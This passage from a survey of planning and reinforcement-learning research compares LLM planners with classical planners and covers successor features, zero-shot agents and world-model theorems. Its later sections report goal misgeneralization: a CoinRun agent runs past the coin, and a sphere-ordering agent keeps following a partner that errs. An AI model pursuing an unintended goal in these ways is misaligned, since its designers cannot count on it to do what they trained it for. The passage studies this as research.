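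Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems. They generated 45 new ones in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a short checklist. It had one attempt and no other software to help, and a separate program checked its plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem. Corrêa and colleagues also ran every problem with all the names replaced by random strings. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360, including results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model that they added later:

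| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out only about four months apart. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from 20 problems to 205 is probably due to GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.

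Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, while LAMA solved 15. On the problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. The language models also used far more computing power. A conventional planner typically solves a problem within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

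### What renaming tests

Debnath and colleagues measured how far language models depend on familiar words by renaming the same 40 blocks world problems in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 67.5% with the ordinary names, 47.5% with half of the names replaced and 40% with all replaced. The shortest plans stayed the same length, so only the words can explain the drop.

Renaming does not always hide the domain. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including the blocks world, and never recognised the other four. Renaming lowered its total by seven problems in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success came mainly from remembering familiar puzzles, the drop should have been larger in the domains it failed to recognise. It did need much longer reasoning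 when the names were random.

None of this tests whether a model's skill depends on its goal, because the goal is still the same arrangement when "A on B" becomes a string of random letters. Testing that requires keeping the words and changing the goal, which these benchmarks already do to some extent. The 45 problems in a domain have different goals and starting situations, and nobody retrains the model between them. In the blocks world, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers, a method that works for any set of towers. For changes of this size, the goal can be varied as freely for a language model as it could for STRIPS.

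Larger changes of goal are harder. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the goal is to find the shortest plan.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used the same domains but a different task. They gave open models eight kinds of question, with 130 examples of each. Some asked about single steps, such as whether an action is possible or what it would change. Others asked which facts can ever become true, or which must become true on the way to the goal. A statistical model with two separate abilities explained the results better than a model with one. Larger language models, and those that wrote out their reasoning, did better on the single-step questions but hardly improved on the others.

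So a model can know how each action works and still be poor at another task that depends on the same facts. These models were weak at working out what is reachable and what is unavoidable, which FF and LAMA do by ignoring delete lists. But the largest models in this study had only 27 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, so the much stronger models that Corrêa and colleagues tested may not have the same weakness.

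### Advice written by language models

A language model can also write a heuristic, which estimates the distance to the goal, and leave the planning to an ordinary search program. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models a domain description, two example problems and sample heuristics from other domains, and asked for a new heuristic as a short Python program. For each domain they collected 25 candidates, tried them on 99 training problems, and used the best one for all the test problems. A bad heuristic could waste time but could not produce an invalid plan, because the search program only returned plans that worked.

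A simple Python planner solved 373 of 720 test problems with heuristics written by DeepSeek-R1, and 243 with FF's heuristic. A much faster C++ planner solved 324 with the best of the standard heuristics. Writing all 200 candidate heuristics for the eight domains cost about $6. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies a similar idea to problems that involve quantities, and reports often matching the leading planners for such problems.

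The heuristic for the blocks world adds 1 for each block in the goal that is in the wrong place, plus 2 for every block on top of it. Like the rule about not disturbing finished towers, it takes the goal as an input and works for any tower. In 2002, people had to write that kind of advice for every new domain. A language model can now write it for less than a dollar per domain, although the quality varies. In the domain where robots paint floor tiles, the planner solved 4 of 90 problems with DeepSeek-R1's heuristic and 10 with FF's.

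These heuristics can overestimate the distance to the goal. This is fine if any plan will do, but the standard way to guarantee a shortest plan requires an estimate that is never too high.

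## MuZero, and agents trained before their goal is known

A planner such as FF starts with a complete description of its domain. A learning agent has to find out how its domain works, and what it learns depends partly on whether it already has a goal. An agent learning to win at chess can ignore anything that doesn't affect the result, but an agent that will only receive its goal later doesn't yet know what it can ignore. Researchers have built both kinds of agent and proved some results about how much extra experience an agent needs if its goal could be anything.

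### One algorithm, a new network for each game

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learns a board game by playing against itself. Its developers give it the rules but no advice on strategy. For each position, its neural network gives every move a probability, which serves as a first guess at what to play. The network also estimates the game's result as a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). AlphaZero improves on the first guess with Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates hundreds of continuations, tries the likelier moves more often, and uses the network's estimate instead of playing each game to the end. It then plays the move that it tried most often in the simulations. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

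DeepMind used this algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate network for each game. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) did the same even for small rule changes. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, they worked with Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, to explore nine variants of chess, including one that forbids castling and one that lets pawns move two squares at any point in the game. They trained a new network from scratch for each variant and for ordinary chess, using the same settings and 1 million training steps each time.

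Eight of the nine variants change which moves are legal, so they change the domain, while the ninth changes only the goal. In ordinary chess, the game is a draw at stalemate, when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. In the ninth variant, the player who forces stalemate wins.

This would have been a good opportunity to test the ordinary chess network with only the goal changed, but Tomašev and colleagues had no need to. They wanted to compare the variants on equal terms, and AlphaZero could simulate the equivalent of decades of human play within a day. Their study therefore doesn't show how well the ordinary network would have played under the new rule. It probably would have kept much of its skill, because most positions are far from stalemate and the search needs only the rules, but it would have misjudged some endgames in which stalemate is the best available result.

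DENDRAL's builders had suggested that a system might be general in how it acquires its specialities. AlphaZero fits that description well, since its learning method works for many games and each trained network specialises in one.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that two general methods that make good use of computing power, search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He gave examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had put their own understanding into their programs, which helped for a while, but programs with less built-in knowledge and more computation eventually did better.

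The essay is a strong reply to one part of the case for the knowledge principle. The builders of expert systems expected people to write down much of the knowledge a program needs, but AlphaZero reached a superhuman level without its developers doing so.

But a trained AlphaZero network contains a lot of specific knowledge about its game, which it acquired through self-play. Sutton's argument is about how a system should get its knowledge, and it leaves open whether the system needs a lot. It also leaves open whether knowledge acquired for one goal is useful for another, because each of his examples has a fixed goal, such as winning at chess.

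### What MuZero's model leaves out

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to compute which position each move leads to during its search. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns its own model to search with. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi and achieved the best results at the time on a set of Atari video games.

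MuZero turns what it observes, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Its model predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward from the current hidden state and an action. Another part of the network estimates the value of each hidden state and suggests moves. MuZero can then run its search entirely on hidden states.

A learned model sounds like the street map in the town example, which works for any destination. However, MuZero's training never checks whether a hidden state matches the real board or screen. It compares only three kinds of prediction with a target:

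- the reward, with the reward that MuZero actually received;
- the suggested moves, with the moves that the search preferred;
- the value, with the rewards over the next few steps plus an estimate of what follows.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the real next state is not among the targets. The model can therefore drop any information that does not help with these three predictions.

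Christopher Grimm and colleagues developed a theory of such models based on value equivalence. Given a set of policies and a set of value functions, a model is value-equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same sum of immediate reward and discounted value of what comes next for every policy and value function in those sets. Smaller sets let a model leave out more. Their *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses the theory to interpret MuZero, and shows that a simplified version of MuZero's training pushes the model towards this kind of equivalence.

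Suppose a model of the town only has to predict arrival times for drivers who always take the quickest route to the station. It could store a single number, the minutes remaining, and count down. Its predictions would all be correct, but it couldn't be used to find the hospital because it wouldn't distinguish between streets.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far MuZero's model could be trusted beyond the agent's usual behaviour. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually produced.

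The models were accurate over a few steps of the agent's own behaviour, but less accurate over longer sequences and for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were very inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search cannot find a good policy if the model predicts poor results for it.

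He and colleagues then removed the move suggestions that normally guide the search, so that it had to rely on the model alone. The search still worked to some extent for the pole, though much less well than with a perfect model, but it failed completely for the spacecraft and for Breakout. Besides saving time, the suggestions evidently keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

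The reward stayed the same in all these tests, so they do not directly measure how MuZero would cope with a new goal. But the model was weakest on unfamiliar behaviour, which a new goal usually requires. It would also have to predict a reward it had never received, and the hidden state might have dropped the information needed to do so. He et al. warn that versions of MuZero with additional training targets might do better.

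A model's usefulness for other goals therefore depends on what its builders train it to predict. In *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks*, Ellefsen and Torresen (2019) reused an agent that played the video game Doom. The agent had learned to predict how its actions would affect its ammunition, its health and the number of monsters it had killed. Its goal was a set of weights for these three quantities, and its original developers had varied the weights at random during training.

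Ellefsen and Torresen made the game harder and added a large penalty for dying. With its original weights, the agent was too aggressive and often died. They kept the predictive model unchanged and trained a small second network to choose new weights. The agent then did significantly better, mainly by paying more attention to its health.

They report that this took 5,000 one-minute games, compared with about 95,000 for training the original agent. But they also report testing each candidate network eight times, which would bring the total to 40,000 and make the reduction much smaller. The agent was also restricted to goals that depend on its three quantities, so no choice of weights could make it look for an exit.

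### Learning where a policy leads

In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993), Peter Dayan proposed a more general way to separate an agent's knowledge from its reward. He introduced the successor representation, which records how often an agent can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose an environment has three states. The agent moves from A to B, then from B to C, and stays at C for good. The discount is 0.5, so each step into the future halves the weight of a visit. Starting from A, the agent visits A now, which counts as 1, and B one step later, which counts as 0.5. It is at C from the second step onwards, which counts as 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.5. The full table is:

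| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The value of a starting state is the sum, over all states, of expected visits times reward. If C has a reward of 1 and the other states have none, then A, B and C have values of 0.5, 1 and 2. If the reward moves to B, the agent multiplies the same table by the new rewards and gets 0.5, 1 and 0, without having to learn anything new about the environment.

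However, the table describes one fixed policy. Suppose the agent could also have chosen to stay at B. That would have been pointless while the reward was at C, but with the reward at B, staying is best. Staying there for good is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 from B, and 1 from A. The old table gives half these values. It correctly evaluates the old policy under the new goal, but the new goal calls for a different policy, which has a different table.

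*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by André Barreto and colleagues, extended Dayan's idea to environments with too many states for a table. Their agent predicts future totals of features, such as distance travelled or objects collected, and a goal is a set of weights on those features. An agent that has already learned several policies can evaluate each of them under a new goal and choose the action with the highest predicted value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as each of the old ones. It may still fall short of the best policy for the new goal, and somebody has to choose suitable features in advance, as *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

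Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such knowledge helps when the goal moves. Their agents had to cross a ten-by-ten grid to reach a goal that moved from corner to corner every 100 attempts. An agent that reused its successor features when the goal moved averaged 34.5 steps per attempt, while one that reused ordinary learned values averaged 99.5.

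The agent had this advantage only if it went back to exploring randomly each time the goal moved. When it explored at a constant, lower rate, it learned to reach the first corner but ran out of time when the goal moved to the others. It succeeded again when the goal returned to the first corner. Lehnert and colleagues concluded that successor features give an agent a starting point for a new goal, but that the agent has to relearn them as its policy changes.

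### Choosing a policy for any reward

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), by Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier, introduced forward-backward (FB) representations, an attempt to learn about a whole family of policies at once. Each policy has a code, z, which is a list of numbers. One network, B, assigns a list of the same length to every state. Another network, F, takes a state, an action and a code, and produces a third list.

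Training adjusts F and B together so that the dot product of F(s, a, z) and B(s′) estimates how much the agent will visit state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. This estimate is relative to how common s′ is in the training data. Together, F and B work like a compressed set of successor tables, one for each policy.

To set a goal, a user assigns rewards to a sample of states. The agent multiplies B(s) by the reward for each state s and averages the results, which gives the code for that goal:

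z = average of B(s) × r(s).

The expected future reward of an action is then F(s, a, z) · z, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The agent takes the action with the highest total. If F and B are exact, this policy is the best one for the reward, and finding it takes no further training or planning.

Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) found that, with good training data, an agent using FB representations still reached 85% of the performance of agents trained for each specific reward, though it had never received those rewards in training.

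Researchers have since applied the method to bodies with many joints. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes a simulated humanoid that can copy a movement or maximise a reward without retraining. Its training also used recordings of human movement, and it has trouble with goals very unlike those recordings, such as moving along the ground. It senses only its own body, so it cannot find its way around a room or handle objects.

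*BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on this method to control humanoid robots, again with new tasks given as prompts. *P-BFM* (2026) adds perception of the ground. The code z specifies what the robot should do, and a separate part of the system determines how to do it on the terrain ahead, so the same code can produce different movements on flat and uneven ground.

It is more doubtful whether one representation can serve every reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact FB representation needs lists at least as long as the number of state-action pairs. A robot's joints can take infinitely many positions, so any usable list is too short. When the lists are too short, there are always some rewards for which the agent's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong.

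Zheng and colleagues also found a circular dependency in FB's training. F has to describe where each policy leads, but the policies are defined by F, so the correct description changes whenever F does. They trained FB for 100,000 steps in an environment with only three states and three actions, and it still failed to converge to a correct solution.

Their alternative, one-step FB, learns only where the behaviour in the training data leads, and then makes a single improvement for the new goal. In the three-state chain with the reward at B, moving on from B is worth 1, while staying for one step and then following the old policy is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The agent makes this same comparison at every step, so it stays at B for good. One improvement is enough in this case, but some goals need several.

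The table gives some of the average scores on new tasks from the benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues used. Higher is better, but scores in different rows are not comparable. The last column shows the best of the five other methods they tested.

| Tasks | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Running cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
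| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving a single cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

One-step FB did better than FB in eight of the ten sets of tasks, although it covers fewer policies in theory. Both did very badly at moving a cube to a specified place. Some of the better methods learn distances to goals, which leads Zheng and colleagues to suspect that one-step FB has trouble with goals that have a reward in only one place. An agent trained before its goal is known can be good at many goals and nearly useless for others in the same domain.

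### The price of being ready for any goal

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much experience an agent needs if it must explore before it receives its goal. The agent explores for a number of episodes without any reward. Someone then chooses a reward, possibly the hardest one for the agent, and the agent must find a nearly optimal policy without exploring further.

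In an environment with S states and A actions, an agent that knows its one reward from the start needs a number of episodes roughly proportional to S × A. If it has to be ready for every reward, the number is roughly proportional to S² × A. Both figures leave out other factors, such as episode length and the accuracy required. With 1,000 states and 3 actions, S × A is 3,000 and S² × A is 3 million. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of S.

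Intuitively, this factor arises because an agent with one goal mainly needs a single number for each action, the average value of its result, while an agent that must be ready for every goal needs the probability of ending up in each of the S states.

The algorithm practises on many artificial goals before the real one is known. For each state in turn, it sets a temporary reward for reaching that state and uses an ordinary learning method to find a policy that gets there. It then follows a mixture of these policies to collect data on what each action does. It can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, because they hardly affect the total reward. When the real goal arrives, the agent plans with the probabilities it has estimated from these data.

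Preparing for a finite list of goals takes far fewer episodes. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) showed that for N goals, the number of episodes grows roughly as log(N) × S × A. Going from a thousand goals to a million only doubles log(N). *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that any reasonably sized list of fixed rewards takes about as many episodes as a single reward, apart from logarithmic factors.

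The difference arises because limited data always leave some errors in the agent's estimates. Someone who may choose any reward can find one that depends on exactly those errors, but a reward from a fixed list is unlikely to do so. The agent therefore needs most of the extra data to be ready for every conceivable goal, not to handle many goals. This only partly supports the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that agents able to take any goal require a lot of resources.

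Jin and colleagues point out that developers often adjust a reward repeatedly until an agent behaves as they want. If they collect new experience for each of N versions, the total needed under these bounds is roughly N × S × A, so after about S versions they would have needed less experience if they had explored for every reward at the start.

These results cover the experience an agent needs, but not the computation it needs to plan afterwards. They also treat every state as separate, so they are of little use for chess, which has far too many states to visit. Agents in large domains have to rely on similarities between states. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) shows that such agents can explore efficiently without a reward if the environment's transitions follow a simple linear pattern, but may need exponentially many episodes if only the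 optimal values do.

### Do general agents need a world model?

Jin and colleagues' algorithm prepares for every goal by learning how its environment works. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal model of the world, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues replied to this view with a theorem showing that an agent able to reach enough different goals must have learned such a model.

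Besides competence at many goals, the theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of each transition never changes. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and does not act at random.

The proof is a method for extracting the probabilities. Suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts, and an experimenter wants to learn this from a robot's behaviour. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can satisfy in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then try the door 100 times with at most k successes, or raise its right arm and then try 100 times with more than k successes.

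The robot must choose an arm before it tries the door. If k is 29, more than 29 successes is slightly more likely, so a perfect robot raises its right arm. If k is 30, at most 30 successes is more likely, so it raises its left. The experimenter repeats the question with different values of k, sees the robot switch arms at 30, and concludes that the door opens about 30% of the time. An imperfect robot may switch slightly early or late, but the error matters less as the number of attempts increases.

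Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of goals. But it doesn't need to know much about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, n = 101 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error bound given at the start allows an error of almost 0.005, about five times the event's probability.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to pursue longer sequences. These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small environment.

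The theorem is consistent with the findings about MuZero, which trains for one reward at a time. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate model is enough, in principle, to find a good policy for any well-defined goal. But finding that policy is a planning problem, and Bylander showed that planning can be extremely hard even with complete knowledge of the domain.

Adapting to changes in an environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in it, as Richens and colleagues showed by combining their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt. For example, an agent may know that two things always occur together without knowing which causes the other. This knowledge can be enough for any goal while the environment stays the same, but not if somebody changes one of the two.

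*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, removes some of the assumptions behind the earlier result. The result also holds for agents that sometimes act at random, provided they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. Without that condition, an agent could choose between the robot's two options by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes showed that the result needs only choices between two sequences of steps, so an agent can be much less general and still need a world model.

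The extension to agents that see only part of their environment is more surprising, because it covers even an agent that sees nothing. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can satisfy the goals in the proof by moving at random until the right events happen. It needs to know the probabilities only for its first choice, and it may reach its goal without noticing. If the goals were defined by what the agent observes, the agent would not always need to know how the underlying world works.

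Moving at random is a good strategy here only because the goals have no time limit. Cifuentes notes that the result for partly hidden environments might be false if slow success counted for less than quick success. This seriously limits the result's practical value, since a delivery robot that wanders until it happens to find the right address is not competent in any useful sense.

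## Trained agents whose goal was changed or misread

An agent can perform well throughout training and then, in a new setting, skilfully bring about something its designers never rewarded. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Although the agent keeps its skill without pursuing the intended goal, this may not show that competence and goals are separate, because the agent may be skilled only at bringing about that one unintended outcome. Researchers can test this by trying to give the agent another goal.

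### A coin that moved

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still getting around the obstacles.

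An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A replication by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), *CoinRun*, found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A crude policy that chose at random between different ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, and the agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain the difference. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent scored almost the same as before. Langosco and colleagues' agent did somewhat better than a policy that could not see the coin, so the coin may have slightly influenced it.

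A little variety in training largely prevents the problem. The agent went for the coin much more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a more systematic approach, which concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In grid worlds, such methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomised levels, though they did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

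These remedies work only if the coin and the end of the level are in different places in some of the training levels. Varying the goal does not help if the agent can still rely on a misleading clue during training. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. During training, it often had a partner that knew the right order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent still followed. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe its penalties.

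### Reading goals off behaviour

Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there in little time compared with training a model from scratch. They define a goal as any task that the model's behaviour accomplishes without tuning, so a model can have a goal that nobody gave it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended goal in a new setting but behaves in line with a different goal.

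One objection to this definition is that it infers goals from behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit many goals. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or just moving right. To test which, Langosco and colleagues let the character walk through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. Yet its value function gave the highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference to them. The policy and the value function were trained together on the same reward, but they indicated two different goals, neither of which was reaching the coin.

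Shah and colleagues accept that several goals can fit one model, and their definition does not require the model to represent any goal internally. That definition may be enough for anyone worried about harm, because an agent that competently heads for the wrong place is a problem whether or not it represents a goal.

Competent pursuit of the wrong goal is not enough to show that competence is independent of the goal. A navigation program with only a table of turns to the station would competently take a driver there even if the driver wanted the hospital. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires only that an agent earn little reward while its behaviour looks goal-directed. When they tested it on artificial examples, it gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that, much like the station table, always took the shortest path to the goal's old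 position. Shah and colleagues' definition would exclude the table, because nobody can quickly tune it to find the hospital.

The useful evidence is therefore how much work it takes to redirect the agent, which Armstrong and colleagues partly measured. Their method compared scenes from new levels with rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training, and produced two candidates for the intended goal, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could then choose the coin by picking one of two images. After 100,000 further steps of training towards the coin, the agent got it in 71.70% of levels. The standard agent's original training had taken 200 million steps, or 2,000 times as many, so the agent probably already had most of the skill it needed for the new goal. However, it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the step count leaves out the work of producing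 the two candidates. The method is also proprietary, which makes the result harder to check.

### A maze network with a target that can be edited

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in or near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it on about 5,000 new mazes where the path to the cheese branched off from the path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, more often when the cheese was close. Straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, although only the number of steps determines how efficient a route is.

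About halfway through this network, its activity is divided into 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues compared these grids for the same maze with the cheese in different places, and saw that in eleven channels the high values moved with the cheese.

To check this, the researchers replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the branching point changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

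Mini and colleagues then picked a point in one channel that corresponded to another part of the maze and set the number there to a high value. Without retraining, the network often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the network's probabilities of making each correct move on the direct path to the new target. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. These figures are per move, so they are not success rates. At 0.647 per move, the chance of making ten correct moves in a row is only about 1%, although the network could still reach the target after a wrong turn.

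Steering worked best for targets close to the path from the start to the top right corner, and became less reliable further away. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese. Subtracting the activity that the cheese normally produced could also make the network ignore the cheese, but adding more of that activity did not make it more likely to go to it.

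Even so, this is retargeting in a strict sense, because one number out of 32,768 changed and the ability to find a way through a maze carried over to the new target. This seems to have been possible because the cheese's position varied during training, even though it stayed within a small area. Networks trained with the cheese always in the corner square, or in the top right 2 × 2 squares, did not pursue cheese outside the 5 × 5 corner. If the cheese never moves, a network can do just as well by learning the way to one place.

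### What retraining leaves behind

Retraining seems to change a goal more thoroughly than editing a number does, but it may not remove the old goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then retrained copies of these agents to reach a second object, which gave them 12 agents trained on one goal and 96 trained on two. They offered each of the 108 agents a choice between two objects in 276 pairings, some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

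The agents chose systematically. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairings to give each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairings, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Agents trained on one goal and then another still favoured features of the first, even if the second had none of them. If both goals were red, for example, retraining strengthened the preference for red and left the agent with a weaker preference for the new shape.

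Shape generally mattered more than colour in these experiments. But one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained on a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is therefore hard to predict which feature an agent will pick up in a new environment. Within their own mazes, Brown and Young could predict much of the pattern using a model with only 57 adjustable numbers. The model even worked for agents trained on two goals, though they had fitted it only to agents trained on one. But they used a single network design and trained each agent only once, so the details may not carry over to other systems.

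### A new goal halfway through

An agent that receives its goal as an input should be much easier to redirect. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained such agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world from DeepMind with movable objects and up to three players. Goals in XLand combine simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere, seeing an opponent or holding a cube. The world's layout and the other players' goals also vary. The final agent had trained on 700,000 games.

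In training, the agent's stated goal never changed during an episode. The researchers then took 500 test games with simple goals and inactive opponents, lengthened the episodes, and replaced the goal a third of the way through each one. They compared this agent with a copy whose memory was wiped at the change, as if it were starting a new game. The two scored almost exactly the same, so the old goal did not get in the way, and having already explored the world did not noticeably help.

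The variety of goals in training explains much of this. If an agent's stated goal is always to hold the purple sphere, the agent can ignore that input and do just as well, so training doesn't reward using it. When the goal is different in each game, an agent that ignores it will usually fail. Skills such as finding objects and getting up ramps are useful for most of the goals, so an agent can learn them once and reuse them.

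One reason for caution about the result is that early versions of the agent, from which the final one partly learned, were rewarded for achieving a goal and then for undoing it, over and over in the same episode. Their stated goal did not change, but this may have been useful practice for switching. A new agent also learned nothing useful without special methods to encourage exploration and select games of suitable difficulty.

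The agent coped less well with larger changes. It failed at some hand-designed games, including one that required it to lead another player to a particular floor. The researchers then trained it for another 100 million steps, or about half an hour, on each of several such games. It averaged 39% of the highest conceivable score before this training and 77% after it. Agents trained from scratch for the same half hour averaged 9% and scored nothing in most games. The fine-tuned agent also learned to lead the other player. The earlier training was not enough by itself for these goals, but it made learning them much quicker.

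### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. A network can learn to solve these puzzles by trial and error, without the built-in search that MuZero has. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked for plans inside one such network, which had trained on 900,000 levels.

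They trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to read the network's internal activity and predict which way the network would later push a box from each square. The probe was right more than 90% of the time, even for pushes up to 50 steps ahead. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the activity so that the probe would predict a different direction. The box then moved in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Some of the failures were pushes that would obviously have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

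Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) independently found and edited similar plans in simpler, hand-made levels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the plans to particular channels in the network, many of which directly represent a tendency to move in a given direction.

These edits changed the route rather than the goal. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the network to follow a worse plan and then stopped interfering, it usually made a better plan and followed it, so whatever directed it towards getting the boxes onto their targets was still working. They also looked for signs that the network gave each possible plan a value, since changing those values would have been a natural way to change its goal, but they found none. Being able to read and edit a network's plan therefore does not guarantee being able to edit its goal.

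The network handles different target positions without retraining, since they vary from level to level. Making a level unsolvable would be a larger change of goal. Its knowledge of which pushes trap a box would be just as useful for that, but the experiments did not test whether the network could use it that way.

### One goal or many

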